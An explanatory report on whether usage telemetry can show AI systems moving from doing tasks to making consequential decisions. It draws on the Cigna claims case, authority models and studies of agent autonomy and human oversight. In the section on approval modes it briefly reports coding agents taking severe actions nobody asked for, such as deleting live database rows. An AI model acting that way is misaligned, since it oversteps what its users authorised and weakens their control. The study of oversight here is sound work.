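# Can usage telemetry reveal when AI shifts from doing tasks to making decisions?

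## What counts as a decision, and what usage logs record

Usage telemetry is the data that software records automatically while people work with an AI system, such as how much text the system processed, which other programs it operated, how long it ran and what its users approved. Companies collect these records for billing, debugging and security. The same records might help show whether people still make the decisions that carry their names. An organisation that adopts AI usually starts by assigning it tasks, but may end up letting it choose who receives money, treatment or a job. This can happen without any change to policy or the organisation chart, because a person can keep signing every decision after the AI has in effect begun to make them.

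One case, from the American health insurer Cigna, predates today's AI systems. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of procedures that Cigna accepted for it and flagged mismatches. According to former employees, the doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings.

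A federal judge let part of a class action over the practice go ahead in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the briefs on class certification were still to come. Whatever the court finds, a doctor had signed the denials, so a count of signatures would have suggested complete human control. The time spent per case, which reporters found in Cigna's internal documents, cast doubt on that control.

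### Tasks, decisions and matters of degree

A task is a piece of work whose result someone else has specified, such as finding a policy or summarising a doctor's letter. A decision is a choice among real alternatives that commits someone to a course of action. A clerk who applies a fixed tariff has no alternatives and so decides nothing; a draft letter that nobody sends commits no one. A decision is consequential if it materially affects a person's or organisation's rights, money, health, safety or future options. (Laws on automated decisions have definitions of their own.)

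Administrative tasks involve choices that can shape decisions, though companies often describe the boundary between the two as clean. The chief technology officer of the claims firm Crawford told Insurance Business, in *Crawford CTO warns AI could weaken insurance talent pipelines*, that the goal is to automate the administrative tasks around key decisions and not the decisions themselves. But anyone who summarises a file chooses what to leave out. If the summary of a water-damage claim omits the plumber's note on when the leak began, the handler may reject the claim and believe that the judgement was their own. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, makes the general point that an actor that controls which evidence or alternatives other people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it.

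Delegation also comes in amounts. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) expresses it as a weight between 0 and 1:

executed recommendation = weight × AI's recommendation + (1 − weight) × reference recommendation

The reference is an independently validated process that the organisation could follow instead. If the AI proposes a payment of $300, the reference process gives $200 and the weight is 0.5, the organisation pays $250. The formula suits quantities better than yes-or-no choices, such as whether to reject a claim, because those have no intermediate value. For such choices, the degree has to lie in how closely a person examines the proposal, or in which cases a person examines at all.

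One person may also delegate different amounts in different parts of the same job. *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning*, an essay on software products, sorts users' stances towards AI into avoidance, supervision and delegation. In its example, an expert programmer avoids using AI to set a project's overall direction, supervises it on most coding tasks and lets it tidy up test cases without supervision. A single delegation score would not show that this programmer still makes the planning decisions (what to build), as distinct from execution decisions (how to build it).

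Anyone who measures a shift in decision-making has to say whether they are counting individual cases or the rules that settle them. Cigna's list covered tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars, so each denial was small. But when company officials considered adding one nerve test to the list in 2014, they estimated that the change would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that Cigna had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. They added the test, and that one decision by people settled thousands of later claims. A log of individual claims would show the denials but not the decision that produced them. If the people who handle claims lose authority, it may have gone to whoever wrote the rule rather than to a machine.

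### The four stages of automation

Engineers who study automation faced a version of this problem long before language models, in cockpits and control rooms. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided what a person or machine does into four stages:

1. acquiring information;
2. analysing it;
3. selecting a decision;
4. carrying the decision out.

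Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. A radar display may gather and analyse data without human help but leave the choice and the action to a controller.

The model rates the extent of automation on a ten-level scale, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The middle levels matter most for logs. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. A level-5 system therefore logs an approval for every action, but a level-6 system may record only vetoes. If a level-6 log is empty, the person may have been watching constantly or not at all.

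On this scale, the doctors at Cigna worked at level 5, because nothing went out without their signature. The scale describes what the system permits and requires of a person, but not how much the person knew when they clicked.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. It presents an economic model of how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority.

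In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate looks for a good project and proposes one. The superior, who holds the right to decide, chooses how much effort to spend on learning about the options. If she learns what they are worth, she picks the project she likes best, whether or not the subordinate proposed it. If she does not, she accepts the proposal, since choosing blindly would probably turn out worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Rubber-stamping is sensible here as long as the two parties' interests overlap enough, so real authority can shift to the subordinate without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that increase the subordinate's real authority, including overload, urgent decisions and a superior's reputation for not interfering in minor matters, and a busy claims desk meets several of them.

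The model also shows why approvals are poor evidence of who holds real authority. Suppose a superior and a subordinate would favour the same project 95% of the time. A superior who investigates every proposal approves 95% of them, and one who investigates nothing approves 100%. In the second case the subordinate holds all the real authority, yet the approval rate is only five percentage points higher.

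Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, put an AI into this model and asked what happens to the effort of the human who works beside it. Their answer is that effort falls as the AI improves, even where the human keeps the final say, because a good AI is an attractive backstop. With the simple cost function that they use as an illustration, the chance that the human works out an answer unaided is

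human effort = 1 − (AI's reliability × fit)

where reliability is the chance that the AI finds an answer, and fit is how well that answer suits the human, from 0 to 1. Take a fit of 0.9. When the AI's reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, human effort falls from 0.55 to 0.19. Of the projects that go ahead, the AI's share then rises from about 29% to about 79%, with no change in anyone's rights. These numbers illustrate a theory and measure no actual workplace; real people may be more conscientious than the model assumes, or less. But the direction is worth taking seriously, since it implies that a software upgrade alone could move real authority.

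To show who has real authority, a log would need to record something about what the human knew and could do. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* offers a usable test, which treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it.

Sometimes an organization openly gives an AI system the authority to decide. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three fields, found that AI in healthcare assisted clinicians, who kept the final decision. In its finance cases, the system made the consequential decision, and staff remained responsible for explaining the result to customers. The formal arrangement there matched the actual one, so an observer could have learned who decided by asking. Telemetry is most useful when the formal and actual arrangements differ.

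### A claims desk in three arrangements

An imaginary insurer has a desk for small household claims. A storm cuts the power, the food in a customer's freezer spoils, and the customer claims $250. The desk first uses AI to summarise files, later to recommend what to pay, and finally to settle claims. The German insurer Allianz has described something similar to each arrangement in what it has published about its various products.

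Reading the desk's records requires a few technical terms. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one, and providers usually charge by the number of tokens read and written. A ten-page claim file might contain several thousand. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, usually in a loop. The model requests an action, ordinary software performs it and returns the result, and the model requests the next. Each request is a tool call, whether it looks up a policy or pays a customer. A turn is the agent's work from one human message until the agent stops, and it may include one tool call or hundreds. A session is a connected series of turns, such as one conversation.

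None of these units corresponds to a decision. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) note in *Who Delegates to AI?* that one task may span several sessions, that one session may combine several tasks, and that a usage record shows that somebody used AI, not that they rely on it. They look for firmer evidence in about 888,000 public files that instruct agents in particular kinds of work, reasoning that writing such a file takes a deliberate commitment. That argument is fair for tasks, but an instruction file for spoiled-food claims would still not show who decides when the customer's story is doubtful.

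When the AI only summarises, the handler opens the file, reads the summary, checks what seems doubtful and writes the decision. Allianz says that handlers using its Insurance Copilot also verify the information and make the final decision, though that tool makes recommendations too.

Once the AI recommends, the work looks more like Project Nemo, which Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025 for food-spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven agents share the work, which includes checking the customer's cover, matching the claim to a weather event, looking for fraud and setting the payout. One agent summarizes all the agents' decisions for a human, who makes the payment decision. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to the final human review. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the agents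 have taken over the first two stages and most of the third. The reviewer keeps formal authority, but much of what the reviewer knows about the claim comes from the system that made the proposal. Under that condition, Aghion and Tirole would expect real authority to shift to the system.

When the AI settles claims, no human handles the ordinary case. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that in German pet insurance, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, and that the system sends uncertain cases to people. At the imaginary desk, the agent pays straightforward claims itself and refers doubtful ones and likely rejections to a handler.

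The four kinds of record would look roughly like this:

| Record | AI summarises | AI recommends | AI settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Modest: one reading of the file and a short summary | Higher: several agents read the file and one another's output | About the same as when the AI recommends |
| Tool calls | Look-ups of the policy and documents | Look-ups, fraud and weather checks, a proposed payment | The same checks, then a payment order and a letter to the customer |
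| Approvals | None: the handler writes the decision | One click for each claim | A standing permission for ordinary claims; clicks only on referred ones |
| Workflow log | Handler opens the file and decides some minutes later | Handler approves, seconds or minutes after the proposal | System opens and closes most claims; a handler's name on the rest |

Token counts jump when the AI starts making recommendations but barely change when the human drops out, because they measure how much work the machine does rather than who decides. Tool calls and workflow logs do record the move to automatic settlement. The approval rate could even be misleading, because once handlers receive only doubtful claims, they will probably reject more of the AI's proposals than before. The rate would then fall even though the AI had gained much more authority.

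The change is hardest to detect when the AI still only makes recommendations but people stop checking them. A handler may read the file behind every proposal in the first month and read none a year later, yet token counts, tool calls and the number of approvals can stay exactly the same. The change may show up only in the time between proposal and click, or in a record of which documents the handler opened, if anyone kept one.

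### Who holds which record

Such a desk usually involves three kinds of organisation. The model provider runs the language model, a software vendor builds the claims application on top of it, and the deploying organisation, here the insurer, uses that application on its customers' cases. The insurer Allianz, for instance, announced a partnership with the model developer Anthropic in January 2026. The vendor CLARA Analytics launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026).

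The provider holds the token counts and, at least for a time, the text that passed through the model, including the tool calls the model requested. It can count a thousand requests to issue a payment without knowing whether a handler clicked before each one, because the click happens in the vendor's application. The vendor holds those clicks, the permission settings and the record of which tool calls the software carried out, often for many insurers, but it may not know what happened to a claim afterwards.

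The insurer has the workflow log, the payments, the complaints and the appeals, and only it knows how many claims each handler had to clear that day. It often lacks details of how the AI reached a proposal, unless its contract requires the vendor to share them. One company can also fill two of these roles. An insurer that builds its own application also has the records a vendor would hold, and a provider that sells a finished agent directly to users has both token counts and approvals, but still not the outcome of the case.

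No party normally holds all the records, though the insurer comes closest. Allianz reports that in its Australian food-spoilage process, management dashboards compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes, which requires joining such records. Outsiders have more difficulty getting them. At Cigna, the evidence came out through internal documents that reached reporters, and then through years of litigation. Even a willing insurer needs a case number shared across all three companies' systems to match a model's proposal to the click that accepted it and the payment that followed.

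## What token counts can show

Token counts are the crudest record that an AI system leaves, but they are hard to avoid keeping. Providers charge by the token, so they count tokens automatically, and customers have a reason to check the bill. A language model cannot assess a claim without processing text, so an accurate count of zero means that no language model took part. Simpler software may still have assessed the claim, since Cigna's list of accepted procedures, for example, would have used no tokens. The counts go back to the first invoice, so an organisation can compare this month with any earlier one, as long as the model and the counting rules stay the same.

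### Tokens and autonomy across types of work

Some evidence links token counts to delegation. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, a study of how people use the company's Claude models, sorted conversations by what they produced, such as an explanation, a translation or an app. For each type of output, it compared the median number of tokens with the AI's average autonomy, which a model scored from 1 to 5. In ordinary chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, types of output that used more tokens also tended to involve more autonomy, with a correlation of 0.68. This makes sense, because building an app leaves the AI far more to decide than translating a text does. Among work conversations, those that build apps use more than three times the median number of tokens, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median.

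Each point in that correlation summarises many conversations and hides the differences among them. For example, two people might each want an app. One types a single sentence and accepts the result, which takes 100,000 tokens. The other argues over every screen for twenty rounds and uses 400,000, but leaves fewer decisions to the AI. If most conversations about apps followed this pattern, autonomy would fall as token use rose among them, yet the correlation across types of output could still be 0.68.

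Anthropic also found that conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. But they also had 1.53 times as many turns, so some of the extra tokens came from people staying involved.

Token counts also don't reliably reflect the value of the work. They tend to rise with the wages of the occupation that normally does a task, but pharmacists are an exception. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants ($68 an hour against $24), yet conversations about their tasks use about one twentieth as many tokens. Wages are only a rough guide to what is at stake, but a question about whether two drugs are safe together could be both short and important.

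The correlation is also a poor guide to a single firm. A firm that starts building more apps will use more tokens and probably score higher on autonomy, even if it delegates no more than before on each kind of work (a mix effect).

### Small refusals and large programs

Tasks that use similar numbers of tokens can have very different consequences. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that an AI system uses 1,500 tokens to read and refuse a short claim, and 2 million to rebuild a small program. Ten thousand refusals then take 15 million tokens, and eight rebuilds take 16 million. The refusals affect 10,000 customers, while the rebuilds may affect nobody outside the IT department.

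The token total can even fall as the AI gains authority. If the insurer hands over another 1,000 refusals to the AI in a month when its programmers rebuild one fewer program, it uses 500,000 fewer tokens than the month before. Weighting tokens by the stakes would fix this only if somebody had already matched the tokens to decisions, and by then it would be simpler to count the decisions.

### Why the same job can use very different numbers of tokens

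In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 real software problems, four times each. In their summary, they report that such agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting or reasoning about code. In their detailed results, the ratio is about 1,200 for a chat of several rounds and 3,500 for a single-round reasoning problem. They also report that token use can differ by up to 30 times between runs on the same problem, though the largest of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest.

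Even a twofold difference in token use between runs makes it hard to infer an agent's authority from token counts. The agents in this experiment had the same assignment in every run and no human to consult, so differences in delegation cannot explain the variation. Much of the extra token use in high-token runs coincided with repeatedly opening and editing the same files. Token use also did not closely match how hard experts thought the problems were. Of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem in the over-an-hour group.

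Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, came closer to varying delegation itself. He ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five problems from the same collection and changed how much the instructions specified. Cutting a full specification to a bare description of what the user wanted left the agent more to work out and raised spending by 29.7% on average, as we would expect if token counts tracked delegation. But turning the model's thinking effort from low to maximum raised the average cost of a run nearly fivefold, from $0.117 to $0.561. And a raw error log, the least structured instruction, was the cheapest at low effort on four of the five problems.

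Token counts for identical runs in Smékal's experiment typically varied by a factor of 1.34 around their average. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that a run with the bare description would use more tokens than one with the full specification only about three times in four. Averages over many runs could reveal the difference, but only if the effort setting stayed the same.

Much of an agent's token count consists of text that the model has already read. At each step, the agent typically sends the model the whole history of its work so far. If every step adds the same amount of text, then

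tokens read after n steps = tokens added per step × n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything so far, it reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and about 5 million over a hundred. The agent has taken ten times as many steps, but the token count is about 92 times as high.

Providers store the results of earlier processing in a cache and charge much less when the same text is sent again. In Smékal's runs, the cache hit rate was 96.3%, and newly written output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Bai and colleagues looked closely at one Claude model and found that cached text dominated the cost as well as the volume, so how the cost splits between cached text and output depends on the model and its prices. A company that stopped counting cached text could report a fall of more than 90% in its monthly token total when nothing else had changed.

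Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. Users may never see this text, but it is included in token counts, including Anthropic's figures. A model may well write more of it when checking a sum than when denying a claim.

Switching models also disrupts the series. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. All three models are now old, but a firm that switches models today faces the same problem. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic did not adjust its counts for the model used. In the economic model of Athey, Bryan and Gans, people put in less effort as the AI improves. If the better AI also uses fewer tokens, the token count will fall just as the AI gains real authority.

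### When employers rank staff by tokens

Token counts become even less informative once employees know their use is being tracked. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked token use across more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user averaged 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average per employee. Some employees ran agents for hours to raise their counts. The leaderboard's creator took it down two days after the press reported on it.

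Amazon employees also reportedly ran their company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its leaderboard (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told them that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several feared that managers looked at it anyway. The company later closed the leaderboard, saying it had achieved its purpose. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained that they were not using AI enough.

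These are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They also show that an agent can have autonomy without authority. An agent that runs all night on a pointless project may make every choice itself, but those choices don't commit anyone to anything.

Angie Jones, a former vice-president of engineering at the payments company Block, said in LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing and the search for AI metrics that matter* (2026) that token counts had helped her track adoption early on. She stopped using them once adoption was clear, and she expects that companies may soon reward efficient use rather than high use. Staff would then use fewer tokens, even if no decisions had moved from AI back to people.

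An engineer at another large technology company told LeadDev about a framework that grades colleagues on four levels by how much cognitive work they delegate and how effectively. This is more relevant than a token count, but it doesn't measure whether AI is making the decisions. Engineers at the top level direct several agents and write detailed specifications for them, so they may delegate almost all the execution but keep the planning decisions.

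### Company and national totals

Google regularly announces how many tokens its models process. In the May 2026 speech *I/O 2026*, the company's chief executive, Pichai (2026), gave a monthly total of over 3.2 quadrillion, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. He called tokens a "proxy" for the scale of adoption and described many of them as "representing a problem being solved".

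Outside developers and businesses, who use the models through programming interfaces (APIs), accounted for about 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 820 trillion a month. That is roughly a quarter of the total. Much of the rest presumably comes from Google's own products, including the AI summaries in its search engine. A person who receives a summary with their search results has used tokens without delegating anything, and may not have wanted the summary.

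Google's later announcements count only API tokens. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, gave about 22 billion a minute in July, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported nearly 32 billion a minute in October, or about 1.4 quadrillion a month. API traffic grew by about two thirds from May to October, but comparing the October rate with May's figure for all products would wrongly suggest that use had fallen by more than half.

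China has an official national count. According to the technology news site TechNode (2026), a deputy head of the country's National Bureau of Statistics told a briefing in April 2026 that daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens in March, up more than 40% from the end of 2025. That is about 100,000 tokens a day for each person in the country. Because agents reread their own history, the agent in the example above would use that many in 14 steps.

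Liu Liehong, who heads China's National Data Administration, drew a bolder conclusion from the growth, linking it to a move "from conversational AI to decision-making intelligent agents" in remarks carried by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. The count supports at most the part about agents. Agents use more tokens than chatbots, so a steep rise is consistent with wider use of agents, but it would look the same whether those agents were deciding loan applications or tidying up code. Liu's earlier description of tokens as a "settlement unit" between AI suppliers and their customers, reported by Fortune (2026), fits the data better.

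By June the national figure had passed 500 trillion tokens a day, more than three and a half times the March level. TechNode notes that the figure measures processing rather than the number of users, and that agents repeatedly retrieve information and read context. The growth could reflect more users, longer agent runs, a change in what officials count, or all of these.

### Where token counts help

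Token counts can help measure delegation, mainly as a supplement to better records. They can show how much of an organization's AI activity those records cover. If an insurer keeps full decision records only for agents that use 70% of its tokens, 30% of its AI activity, by volume, falls outside those records. The share of decisions missing could be much larger or smaller than 30%, because short refusals use so few tokens, but the insurer knows there is a gap and can find out which systems are in it.

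A sudden change in tokens per case is also a good reason to look closer. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) reports that the e-commerce company Shopify replaced its leaderboard with a usage dashboard and added "circuit breakers" that catch runaway agents and flag abnormal daily spending. Conaway, who writes for the software research programme DORA, considers company-wide totals meaningless and individual scores harmful, and suggests measuring by team, application or use case. A claims desk could do this by tracking tokens per food-spoilage claim. If that figure triples in a week with no new model or setting, the agent may have started doing something new, and somebody should read a few of its logs.

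Finally, an invoice can contradict what people say about their use of AI. Suppose the desk reports that its AI only summarises files, 2,000 a month at about 5,000 tokens each, or about 10 million tokens in total. If the provider bills for 60 million, the other 50 million might come from a wordier model, a forgotten test or an agent that has been recommending payments. The check covers only use billed to the company's account, so it misses handlers who paste claims into a chatbot on their own phones and any model that the insurer runs on its own computers.

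## Reading autonomy from tool calls, permissions and run lengths

Unlike a token count, a tool call identifies a particular action and usually includes details such as the customer, the amount and the destination account. An analyst can work out what an agent can commit an insurer to by sorting its tool calls by what they do, then checking which of them it could make without approval.

### Sorting tool calls by what they do

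Four questions sort most calls:

1. Does the call change anything, or does it only read?
2. If it changes something, can anyone undo the change?
3. Does the effect stay inside the organisation?
4. How much money depends on the call, or which of somebody's rights?

On a claim for spoiled food, the agent at the imaginary claims desk might make six kinds of call:

| Call | Changes anything? | Can the insurer undo it? | Reaches outside? | At stake |
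|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the policy | No | Nothing to undo | No | Nothing directly |
| Fetch storm data from a weather service | No | Nothing to undo | Yes, a query | Very little |
| Save a draft payment | Yes | Yes, until somebody sends it | No | Nothing yet |
| Pay the customer $250 | Yes | Only if the customer returns the money | Yes | $250 |
| Mark the claim as suspected fraud | Yes | Yes, if somebody notices | No | The payment, and perhaps future cover |
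| Send a rejection letter | Yes | It can reverse the decision but not unsend the letter | Yes | The customer's rights under the policy |

A filter for irreversible or external actions would miss the fraud marker, because the marker never leaves the insurer's system and a handler can remove it with one click. But the customer may never hear of it, and a handler has to notice it before removing it.

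Published schemes use similar criteria. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* reports on a workshop that the US standards agency held with about 140 experts. One of its two schemes classifies tools by whether they can only read, write within limits or write freely. It also separates trusted settings from untrusted ones, such as the open internet. Participants also suggested sorting by the severity and reversibility of possible harm.

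Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four labels that indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. A payment tool is not safe to repeat, for example, because the customer would receive the money twice. If a tool has no labels, software should assume that it can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. The labels are only hints, and software must not rely on them unless it trusts whoever supplies the tool. They also describe the tool rather than each call, so a payment tool has the same labels whether it sends $5 or $50,000.

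*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used a language model to sort 177,436 publicly available tools into those that perceive, reason or act. Fourteen human experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of the labels. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of MCP packages that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

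These figures show what developers installed, not what their agents did. Stein had no record of tool calls, and counted each download of a package as a download of every tool in it. The measure of stakes is also rough, because it comes from a survey about whole occupations. Many of the medical tools, for example, process images and cannot authorise a prescription.

General-purpose tools are harder to sort. Their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50% over the period, and nearly all of those downloads included tools that can act. A tool that controls a web browser has the same name whether the agent is reading the news or rejecting a claim. If the claims agent worked through a browser, it could reject a claim by pressing the button that handlers press, and the tool log might record only a click at some screen position. The insurer would have to check the claims system to see what the click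 did.

Even a perfect sort would show the stakes of a call but not whether a handler had approved it.

### Nearly a million calls scored for risk and autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents had made through the company's public API. A Claude model read each call in context, including the earlier conversation, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy meant that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

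Most tool calls were low-risk. Nearly half came from software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, the model was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involved, but sometimes wrong when it labelled a call as having one. For example, it could mistake a message the agent was moderating for a user's instruction. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. This means at least about a quarter of the calls had no human in the loop. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

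Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who supervise less closely. Both explanations could be true without anyone having decided that complex work needs less oversight.

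About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, were irreversible. This can understate how many jobs include an irreversible action, because the share also depends on how many other calls each job makes. If a claims agent makes 24 look-ups and then one payment, only 4% of its calls are irreversible, although every claim it handles ends with one. Sampling by call also gives more weight to long jobs with repeated file edits, which are common in software. For a claims desk, the share of claims that end in an irreversible action without a person's approval would be more useful.

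Risk and autonomy did not consistently rise together. Routine checks on whether a system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk, among the highest averages, but only 3.2 for autonomy. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. The company believes many of the riskiest groups were security tests. It treats the scores as comparative, so a 6 indicates more risk or autonomy than a 4 but does not correspond to a fixed level of either.

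An agent can also score low on autonomy when people have delegated a great deal to it. If the insurer tells its agent to reject every food claim that lacks a receipt, and the agent rejects a thousand, it would probably score low because it is following explicit instructions. As with Cigna's list, people made the rule but did not look at the individual claims.

Anthropic later used two scales that come closer to showing who decided. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database would rate 7 out of 10 for severity, and overwriting a scratch file 0. A severe action that nobody asked for suggests that the agent made a consequential choice itself. Among sessions that a safety system had already flagged,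 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an unrequested action of severity 7 or above, compared with 2.4% of those in which an automated check approved the agent's actions. Users may bring different work to each mode, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the difference may not be due to the approval method or hold across all sessions.

### How long an agent runs

Anthropic also used Claude Code to measure the length of each turn, which is the time an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by its user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

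Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases. Better models alone should have produced a jump at each release, so the company thinks users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

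Run length is a weak proxy for autonomy because many other things change it. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and so does an agent that splits the job among several copies of itself. A slow test program makes a turn longer without giving the agent anything more to decide. Run length is an even weaker proxy for authority. It has the same problem as token counts, since an agent can reject a claim in a short run and may spend a long one only tidying up code.

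Daily totals are also hard to interpret because they can add together the run times of agents working at the same time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of turns in an average day, with simultaneous agents counted separately. The measure also includes gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses, so it may count some time an agent spent waiting for a person.

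Even so, a person who is awake for 16 hours and watches one agent at a time can follow at most 16 of the 71 hours, so agents must have run unwatched for the other 55. That person may still have checked all the results afterwards. Run time can therefore rule out continuous supervision, but it cannot show that anyone handed a decision to an agent.

Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long the jobs people assigned would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. This is a better measure of delegated work than run time because it does not fall when the model gets faster. But a large assignment with a detailed specification may leave the agent fewer important choices than a short, vague one.

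### More automatic approval, more interruption

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

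Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer reject a bad step at the prompt and can only interrupt.

But the same two trends could appear without any active monitoring. The interruption rate is per turn, and longer turns offer more chances to interrupt:

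chance of interruption in a turn = 1 − (1 − chance per action)^(number of actions)

If users interrupt after 0.5% of actions, they interrupt 4.9% of turns with 10 actions and 9.1% of turns with 19. Experienced users would therefore produce roughly the observed increase just by giving the agent longer jobs, without paying more attention to each action.

The two trends may also come from different people. Suppose that 40% of sessions use automatic approval and nobody interrupts them, while users interrupt 15% of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is 9%, even though nobody supervises the sessions with automatic approval. Distinguishing this from Anthropic's explanation would require the interruption rate for automatically approved sessions alone.

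Only some interruptions are the kind of oversight relevant here, where a person notices a bad choice and changes it. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this fall as a sign of growing autonomy, but it also presents the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as part of a move towards more independent agents. Both interpretations may be right, but if so, one cannot tell from the number of interruptions whether autonomy is rising or falling without also knowing what people stopped and why.

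### Permissions granted in advance

A standing permission lets an agent take a class of actions without asking each time. For example, a person might decide once that the agent may pay any food claim under $300, and the agent then settles individual claims under that decision. These permissions are very useful for measuring delegation because each setting has a date, a scope and usually an owner. Unlike token counts and run lengths, the setting can record a transfer of formal authority.

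Such settings are common among programmers. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

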